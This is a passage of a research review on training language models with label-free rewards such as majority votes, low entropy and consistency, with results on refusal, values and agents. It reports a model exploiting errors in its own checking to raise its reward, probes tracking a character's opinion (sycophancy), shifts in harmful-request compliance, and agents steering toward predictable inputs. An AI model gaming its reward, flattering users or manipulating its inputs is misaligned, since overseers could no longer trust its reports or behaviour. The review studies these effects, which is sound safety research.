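One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model received a second prompt to check the rules and the arithmetic, and its verdict determined the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy than when the reward was averaged log-probability. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model began producing solutions that exploited errors in its checking. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

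He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but that is questionable because the same weights produce both the solution and the verdict, without labels. The main difference from majority voting is that the checking prompt ties the verdict to the rules of the puzzle, whereas a majority vote can reward any repeated answer. This helps only if the model can check reliably. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with one of two checking prompts and failed with the other, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

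For Countdown, a short program could check the answers instead, and it would stay equally reliable however much the model changed. He and colleagues included such a program as a comparison, since it provides the true reward. No such program exists for many requests to a deployed language model, so a self-check on those requests would depend on the model's own judgment, which the training also changes.

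## Tests of refusal, compliance and values

Unlike mathematics problems, most everyday requests have no single right answer, and a language model can comply, refuse, hedge or agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A label-free objective could favor one of these responses without visibly changing benchmark scores. There is much less evidence on this than on mathematics, and most of it comes from small models.

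### Majority votes on mixed requests

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using TTRL, which rewards answers that match the majority. The models trained on AMC contest problems, either alone or mixed with other requests. A separate safety model judged how often they complied with harmful requests designed to get past their refusal training, drawn from three collections labeled A, B and C in the table below. Earlier researchers had tuned collection C against Llama-3-8B, the largest of the five models.

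Training on mathematics alone changed harmful compliance by 3 percentage points or less over 250 steps in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. In another, compliance fell by 6 points. The one large change was in Llama-3.2-3B, whose compliance with collection B dropped from 35% to 5%. Khattar and colleagues note this exception without explaining it.

They then added about 50 harmful requests from one collection to the mathematics problems and tested the models on other requests from the same collection. In separate runs, they added 50 ordinary instruction-following requests instead and tested on collection A. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance before and after training.

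| Model | Harmful requests added (A) | Harmful requests added (B) | Harmful requests added (C) | Ordinary requests added (tested on A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
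| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

With harmful requests in the mix, compliance fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. With ordinary requests, it rose in all five models. The consistent direction of these changes is more reliable than any individual figure, because the starting rates vary a lot between experiments. The untrained Llama-3.2-1B, for example, complied with 20% of collection B in the mathematics-only experiment but only 6% in this one, probably because the test requests differed. A change of about ten points in a single model therefore isn't strong evidence.

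In all 20 runs that mixed in other requests, the model also ended with lower accuracy in mathematics than the same model trained on mathematics alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept most of its improvement, rising from 24.0% to between 32.3% and 36.0%, compared with 37.7% without the added requests. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 22.0% to 31.5% when trained on mathematics alone but ended below its starting point in every mixed run. Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed experiments for 350 steps to make up for the diluted data. Matching the original amount of mathematics would have taken 400, so slightly less training on mathematics may account for some of the loss.

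They call this loss a "reasoning tax" and suggest that a model reasons less well as it becomes safer. But adding ordinary requests also hurt mathematical performance while making the models less safe, so greater safety can't be the general cause. A better explanation, suggested by their training logs, is that some models had begun to reuse the same template for many different problems. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, often called a problem a classic and answered 0, even when that was wrong.

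### Does the most common behavior win?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL makes a model refuse the added requests more often if it mostly refused them at the start, and comply more often if it mostly complied. In 12 of the 15 runs with harmful requests, the model refused most of them at the start. Compliance then fell in 11 of those 12 runs and stayed at 1% in the other. These results fit the conclusion, but they also fit a simpler rule, that TTRL makes models refuse more.

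Only three runs can separate the two rules, because only in those did the model initially comply with most requests. All three used collection C. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 82% to 94% compliance, as the amplification claim predicts. Llama-3-8B hardly changed. Qwen2.5-0.5B went from 74% to 0%, contrary to the claim. Over all 15 runs, the amplification rule predicts the direction correctly in 12 and the simpler rule in 13.

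Before training, the model complied with the test requests 74% of the time on average. It must have complied more often than it refused on at least 48% of them, because any request it refused at least half the time has a compliance rate of at most 50%. After training, it complied with none of them. TTRL's separate vote on each request therefore isn't enough to defend the claim, even though the average could include many requests that the model mostly refused.

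### Why uniform behavior wins votes

Khattar and colleagues' explanation for the strength of refusals fits this result better than their general claim does. To hold a vote, TTRL has to reduce each response to a short label. For a mathematics problem the label is the final answer, but here the program took the last token of the response. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so their labels often match, while the votes for harmful answers are split because those answers end in many different ways.

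The number of votes for a behavior's leading label therefore depends on two things:

(share of responses showing the behavior) × (share of those responses with its most common label)

Suppose a model gives 64 responses to a request, complying in 47 and refusing in 17. If 10 of the refusals end the same way and no more than 5 of the compliant responses share an ending, the refusal with the shared ending wins the vote. Those 10 responses get a reward of 1 and the other 54 get 0, although nearly three quarters of the responses were compliant. The update makes that refusal more likely, so it has a larger lead in the next vote.

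A majority-vote reward favors behavior whose outputs produce the same extracted label, even if another behavior is more common. In mathematics this bias often helps, because correct answers to a problem match each other while wrong answers tend to vary. This reason doesn't apply to open-ended requests, where the best kind of response need not be the most uniform.

How common each behavior is still affects which one training favors. At 74% compliance, refusals must match each other about 2.8 times as often as compliant responses do for training to favor refusal. The required ratio rises to about 4.6 at 82% compliance and 9 at 90%. This could explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B switched to refusing while the two models with higher compliance did not. But three models are too few to confirm this, and they may also differ in how uniformly they refuse.

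Taking more samples wouldn't remove the bias. It would reduce only the errors that Wang and colleagues attribute to sampling luck, so if a stock refusal is the most frequent label, it would win the vote even more reliably.

Khattar and colleagues also tried two other ways of handling labels. In one, they gave no reward when the winning label wasn't a number, so that only mathematics problems could affect training. With this filter, adding harmful requests no longer increased Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusals or reduced its gains in mathematics. This is good evidence that votes on the harmful requests had caused both effects, although it comes from one model.

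In the other variation, every response without a number got the same blank label. Refusal increased more in some preliminary experiments, but not consistently across models and collections. The result is hard to interpret because the blank label covers both refusals and compliant responses that contain no number.

### Refusals under an entropy reward

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found a similar preference for refusals with a reward that uses no votes or labels, so the preference may not be just a quirk of using the last token as the label. In four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, refusals had an average entropy per token of 0.48 to 0.91, depending on the model, while harmful answers had 1.02 to 1.41. They then trained the models on 15,000 unlabeled prompts, using low average entropy as the reward and a KL penalty to limit the changes. The models resisted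 83% to 96% of attempts to get harmful answers from them before training, and about 99% or more afterward.

Control experiments with two of the models show that the reward caused this change.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |

Reversing the reward reversed the effect, and a random reward had almost none.

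Shen and colleagues attribute the low entropy of refusals to safety training, which repeats a limited set of refusal templates and so makes a refusal very predictable once it has begun. They describe the low entropy as a sign that models already know when they should refuse, but their explanation supports the reading that it reflects familiar wording. An entropy reward favors predictable refusals whether or not the request is harmful.

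The side effects fit this interpretation. Late in training, the model sometimes refused harmless questions. When Shen and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the model's resistance to harmful requests reached 99.7%, but its scores fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 points on a coding benchmark. They recommend stopping training early or keeping a moderate penalty.

This experiment is strong evidence that an entropy reward can change a model's behavior outside mathematics. It is weaker evidence that a uniform behavior can overtake a more common one, because the models probably refused many of the harmful training prompts from the start. The single run with Qwen2.5-0.5B is still the clearest example of the second effect.

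### Why ordinary requests weakened refusals

Uniformity doesn't easily explain why adding ordinary requests made all five models tested by Khattar and colleagues more compliant with harmful ones. They think that TTRL rewarded the models for following instructions, and that this habit carried over to harmful requests. That is plausible, but a vote on the last token of an open-ended answer is weak evidence of whether the model followed the instruction, so the rewards may have been close to arbitrary.

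Other kinds of training can also weaken refusals. Khattar and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary instruction tuning, with example answers supplied, made models more harmful. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) trained models only to predict the text of the user's request. This raised the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten answers complied from 4% to 17% on average, although the largest models barely changed. The training objective uses no labels and rewards neither confidence nor agreement, so refusals can weaken even when nothing in the objective favors compliance.

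Shen's random-reward runs show that not every update has this effect, but Shen used different prompts and models from Khattar. Repeating Khattar's runs with random rewards on the same ordinary requests would show how much of the added compliance comes from the vote.

### Predicting one person's values

Unlike refusal templates, which are largely the same for everyone, values differ from person to person. Agarwal and colleagues tested entropy minimization on a task in which the model reads statements about a person and predicts whether that person would identify with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 65.9% of the time before training. Its accuracy was 66.0%, 66.0% and 66.3% after training with three versions of entropy minimization, essentially no improvement.

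Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence reflects broad values learned in pretraining, which are a poor guide to what a particular person believes. Increasing that confidence would then only strengthen the stereotype. This explanation is reasonable, but accuracy alone can't confirm it, because the same score could result from unchanged predictions or from new errors that offset the corrections.

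The task also measures how well a model predicts someone else's values, so a model could become more one-sided in its own answers to moral or political questions without any change in its score.

### What consistency picks out

A model that always refuses, always agrees with the user or always tells the truth can be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine which of these policies training will reach. Research on finding knowledge inside language models has studied the same problem in a form that allows a proof.

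*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which tries to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's internal activations instead of its written answers. The method shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A small classifier called a probe reads the activations and outputs p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that "yes" and "no" are correct. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

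[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term rewards confidence, since it is zero only if the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss are then always zero, even though the probe ignores whether the answers are true. What a probe learns must therefore depend on something outside the loss, such as which property is most prominent in the activations.

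Their experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. They added one of two irrelevant words at random to prompts asking whether a movie review was positive or negative. The accuracy of label-free methods fell to chance, and many of the probes learned to detect the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of a fictional character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt strongly favored this result by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

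These probes leave the language model unchanged, so the experiments don't show how training would change its behavior. They show that following someone's opinion, which would be sycophancy in an assistant, can satisfy both a confidence term and a consistency term.

### When consistency finds the intended concept

A consistency objective can also work very well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label examples as true or false with no correct labels to learn from. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

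α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

Here α sets the balance between the two parts. The labels score well if the model can predict each one from the others, which suggests that they all reflect one concept. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels.

The method reached 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. It reached 90.9% at judging whether answers to tricky factual questions were true, compared with 92.0% for correct labels. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human judgments. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It matched an assistant trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and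 safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison measures agreement with that model's preferences.

This success depends on the model already having the relevant concept and on the prompt suggesting it. In one test, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. Its accuracy was no better than chance, because it had no reason to connect quality with the sun.

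The other test removed the penalty for contradictions, a simple rule written by the researchers that rules out labeling A better than B and also B better than A. Without it, the search almost always gave every response comparison the same label, since identical labels are easy to predict from one another. So this objective too favors uniform outputs, and the penalty kept the search from reaching them. The labeling model also stayed fixed during the search, which avoids the feedback that led majority-vote training to collapse.

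*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a more general account of methods like this one. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors in different contexts, and shows that maximizing it selects the behaviors with the shortest description under the pretrained model. Truthful behavior could be the simplest to describe, but a blanket rule such as refusing everything might also have a short description. The paper treats coherence as a supplement to labels, not a complete substitute, much as Grandvalet and Bengio treated entropy.

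### Sycophancy, politics and truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested what label-free methods find when other features compete more strongly with truth, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They included contrast-consistent search and a simplified version of Wen's method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had studied such simplified methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* to learn which parts of Wen's method matter, and the simplified version produced labels of similar accuracy to the original's.

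In one task, the methods had to choose which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the loss seems to depend on how salient the distraction is to the model.

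Another task was to label public political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also overconfident about values. When the data mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objectively right answer, the methods were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics.

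Methods trained with correct labels on easier tasks had many of the same problems, so these failures aren't unique to label-free objectives. None of the methods in these tests fine-tuned the model. An assistant trained on such labels could learn to agree with its users or to favor one political side, but showing this would require testing the assistant before and after training.

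## Experiments with learners that can change their own inputs

A language model that holds a conversation or operates a website affects what it reads next, so it could become more confident without getting better at anything by creating situations where it is already sure what to write. Training on confidence might produce this behavior as a habit in one setting or, on the dispositional reading, as a goal the model pursues across settings.

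### How a confidence reward could reach the next turn

Suppose a support assistant replies to a customer, reads the response and replies again. Its first reply can ask a closed question, such as whether a light is red or green, or an open one. After the closed question, it will probably be more certain of its second reply. Training will favor the closed question for this reason only if the entropy of the second reply affects the update for the first.

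Let y₁ and y₂ be the two replies, and let Ĥ₁ and Ĥ₂ be their token-entropy estimates. The model's parameters affect the customer's response only through the first reply, so the gradient of the average total entropy is

∇E[Ĥ₁ + Ĥ₂] = E[(Ĥ₁ + Ĥ₂) ∇log π(y₁)] + E[Ĥ₂ ∇log π(y₂)] + E[∇Ĥ₁ + ∇Ĥ₂]

Credit passes between turns only through the product Ĥ₂ ∇log π(y₁). Suppose the model asks a closed question half the time and an open question the other half, and the two questions have the same entropy. The second reply has an entropy of 0.5 nats after the closed question and 3 nats after the open one. Training then raises the logit for the closed question by 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.5, or about 0.63, and lowers the logit for the open question by the same amount. If the program scores each reply separately, this effect is zero.

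This product is part of the policy-gradient term in the decomposition by Huang and colleagues, so methods that keep only the direct term lack it. RENT and TTRL also lack it because they reward single responses. If a majority vote on the outcome of a whole conversation set the reward for every reply, it would give credit across turns.

A model's replies influence what it reads. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) reviews evidence that people change their prompts in response to a model's behavior. A model also reads its own output. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), output entropy fell over long texts when the sampling temperature was low, but stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. The paper proposes that this happens because a model becomes more certain when the text it reads matches its predictions. Predictable text could then make further text more predictable even with fixed weights,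 and a model trained on a confidence reward could exploit this.

### Rewards for familiar surroundings

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents in video games and robot simulations for staying in familiar states. During each episode, a program fits a probability model to the states the agent has visited so far. The reward for reaching a new state sₜ is

r = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

where pₜ₋₁ is the model fitted to the earlier states. The agent also sees the fitted model's parameters, so it can take into account how its own history changes what will count as familiar. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximizes the total reward over time, which gives each action credit for its later effects.

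With no other reward, the agents learned useful skills. In Tetris, where random pieces pile up unless the player clears them, the agent played almost perfectly and did as well as an agent trained on the game's actual penalty for losing. In the shooter game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff and kept its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents given the opposite reward, for novelty, got worse at Tetris over time and made the humanoid fall more often.

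The agents could also accept short-term surprise to reduce it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the exits to a safe room were in different places each time, so searching for them was surprising at first. The agent still learned to search, but it needed an added exploration bonus to discover the safe room.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly on their own. In a quiet environment, where nothing happens unless the agent acts, staying still makes every state look like the last one and earns a high reward. They therefore expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

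This is a version of the dark-room problem, which Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed in 2012. The problem is to explain why animals don't sit in a dark, silent room if brains minimize surprise. The usual answer, given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on what an animal already expects. An animal that expects food and company would find the dark room very surprising.

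This answer requires expectations that don't simply adjust to the room. SMiRL can include such expectations. When Berseth and colleagues started its probability model with a picture of a Tetris board, the agent tried to recreate the picture. By default, though, the probability model learns only from the current episode, so a long stay in a dark room would make the room familiar. An entropy reward on a language model's outputs doesn't prevent the problem either, because it measures how confident the model's next-word predictions are, not whether the situation matches the model's usual expectations.

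SMiRL rewards predictable inputs, whereas entropy minimization rewards confident outputs. An agent that acts at random in an unchanging room can still earn a high SMiRL reward, and one that is certain of every action can earn a low reward if its surroundings are chaotic. SMiRL is also designed to credit actions for their effect on later rewards. It is good evidence that a reward for predictability can produce elaborate steering when that credit is present, but weak evidence about a loss that scores each prediction separately.

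### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could make their task easier by changing their future inputs. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. They wanted to know whether changing the training procedure, but not the loss, could reveal such an incentive.

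In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made such predictions.

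The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners at once. It periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly changes all the learners' settings. In large populations, learners often gave up accuracy on the current prediction to make the next one easier.

In a second test, agents played a game against their own previous move. Defecting always gave 0.5 more immediate reward, while cooperating raised the next reward by 1. The agents' training counted only the immediate reward, so they should have defected, and agents trained with a plain policy gradient did. Adding the outer loop often made them cooperate.

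Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without an outer loop. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, so its estimate of the current move's value includes benefits that came from the previous move. The plain policy gradient passed the same test, so Q-learning's failure doesn't necessarily apply to confidence rewards.

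Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Some of the faster change could come from better predictions. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%.

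The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any change one learner makes. In both simple tests, it brought the behavior close to the level seen without an outer loop, except in some small populations. It did not work well in the recommender simulation.

These learners had real targets, such as clicks, so changing their inputs improved their accuracy. Entropy minimization has no such target, and methods like Tent have no outer loop. But a company could easily add an outer loop by running many adapted copies of an assistant and keeping the most confident ones. This selection would favor copies whose conversations had become easy, even if no single update assigned credit across turns.

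### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

A model can learn to steer its inputs without having certainty as its goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these are usually about something other than reward. If a person rewards a robot for putting away trash, training strengthens the computations the robot used to recognize and move the trash. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

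Turner argues that training agents to get high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because selection favors everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If the robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly want to maximize it.

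The best reply is a comment in the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*. In its example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the experimenter moves the reward to the other one. With the same kind of training, a recurrent network that sees its past rewards can learn to change levers after a few failures, even once its weights are frozen. Policy gradient training has then produced a network that tracks reward and acts to get it.

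Turner limits his claim to policy gradients without an explicit model of the environment, and the example uses such a method. It shows that the training method alone can't rule out reward pursuit, though not that most trained models pursue reward. The recurrent network needed to receive its rewards as input and to train where the rewarded action changed, because otherwise a fixed habit would have worked just as well.

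A language model might meet the first condition without anyone showing it a reward. *From Simulation to Enaction* describes internal features that track the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which many confidence rewards use. Turner notes that he had not analyzed how pretraining changes his argument, and a pretrained model has probably already read about rewards.

The second condition is much harder to meet with small, label-free updates. If stock phrases or refusals reliably have low entropy, the updates can raise the reward just by making them more common, without the model monitoring its confidence. Turner's account therefore seems to fit a few dozen updates on similar requests better. The reply becomes more relevant in long runs over varied conversations, where credit is assigned across turns and different situations require different ways of becoming certain.

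### Language-model agents that adapt

Several experiments come close to testing this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, adapted agents that browse websites and call software tools. At each step, the program adjusts one small vector so that the model better predicts the text already in its input, including the page and the agent's past actions. The loss uses no labels, and the program resets the vector to zero after each episode. Success rates improved steadily. However, the loss does not reward the agent for making the next page predictable.

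Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, trained agents mid-episode on text the agents had just written. An update changes the agent's next actions, which supply text for later updates. They call the harmful form of this a repeated self-training loop, in which a stuck agent keeps training on the actions that got it stuck. To counter this, they gave less weight to phrases that had appeared in earlier updates.

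On 140 simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7% of the time without adaptation, 53.1% with plain training on its own text and 55.7% with the remedy. In failed episodes, plain training moved the model much further from its starting point than the remedy did (a KL divergence above 2.0, compared with less than 0.5).

An agent can therefore make its own training data more repetitive through its behavior, even though this loss assigns no credit across turns. But repetition alone would be poor evidence of steering, because the unadapted agent also came to repeat over 80% of its earlier text in games that the agent won only with the remedy.

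In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents before use, both to complete tasks and to predict what they would observe next. A program checked each prediction and gave a small reward for improvement over the last one. In the household tasks, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to nearly zero.

The problem arose largely because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts. When every attempt fails, small differences in prediction reward are almost the only differences left, and the division magnifies them. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller didn't help, but removing the division restored normal performance. Unlike a confidence reward, the prediction reward gave no credit for confident but wrong predictions, because it measured predictions against the environment.

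No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent adapted during use still steers toward predictable situations on new tasks after adaptation stops. These studies used benchmarks, so they don't show whether any assistant in public use updates its weights from its own confidence. Adaptation after deployment can also use signals other than confidence. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) based its weight updates on rewards that a program could verify, and its largest gain from any single method came from keeping experience in the model's context.

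### An experiment that could decide the matter

A direct test could use an agent that handles simulated customer requests over a fixed number of turns, because ending a conversation early also lowers its total entropy. At several points, the agent would choose between a source that always returns similar text and one whose text varies. Both would be equally useful for the task during training. Researchers would train copies of the same model with different rewards.

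| Group | Reward for each reply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Credit across turns | Low entropy in this reply and all later ones | Gives the full incentive to steer |
| No credit across turns | Low entropy in this reply only | Shows habits that form without the incentive |
| Shuffled credit | Low entropy in this reply and in the later replies of a different conversation | Controls for the extra noise in the reward |
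| Task success | Completing the request | Shows the effect of ordinary training |

The researchers would then freeze the weights and give every group new tasks in another subject, with sources that look different. This time, the predictable source would be less useful. If training with credit across turns had created a disposition to seek certainty, the group trained that way would choose the predictable source more often than the others and so complete fewer requests.

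Partway through each new task, the researchers would also swap which source was predictable, as with the payouts of the two levers. An agent that seeks certainty should switch to the newly predictable source after a few turns, while one with a fixed habit should stay with its earlier choice. If the group trained without credit across turns chose the predictable source just as often, the preference would probably be a side effect of training on confidence in general.

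A negative result would mean little unless the first group had learned to prefer the predictable source during training. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little capacity or training. The researchers should therefore train the first group until it shows this preference, then test whether the preference carries over.
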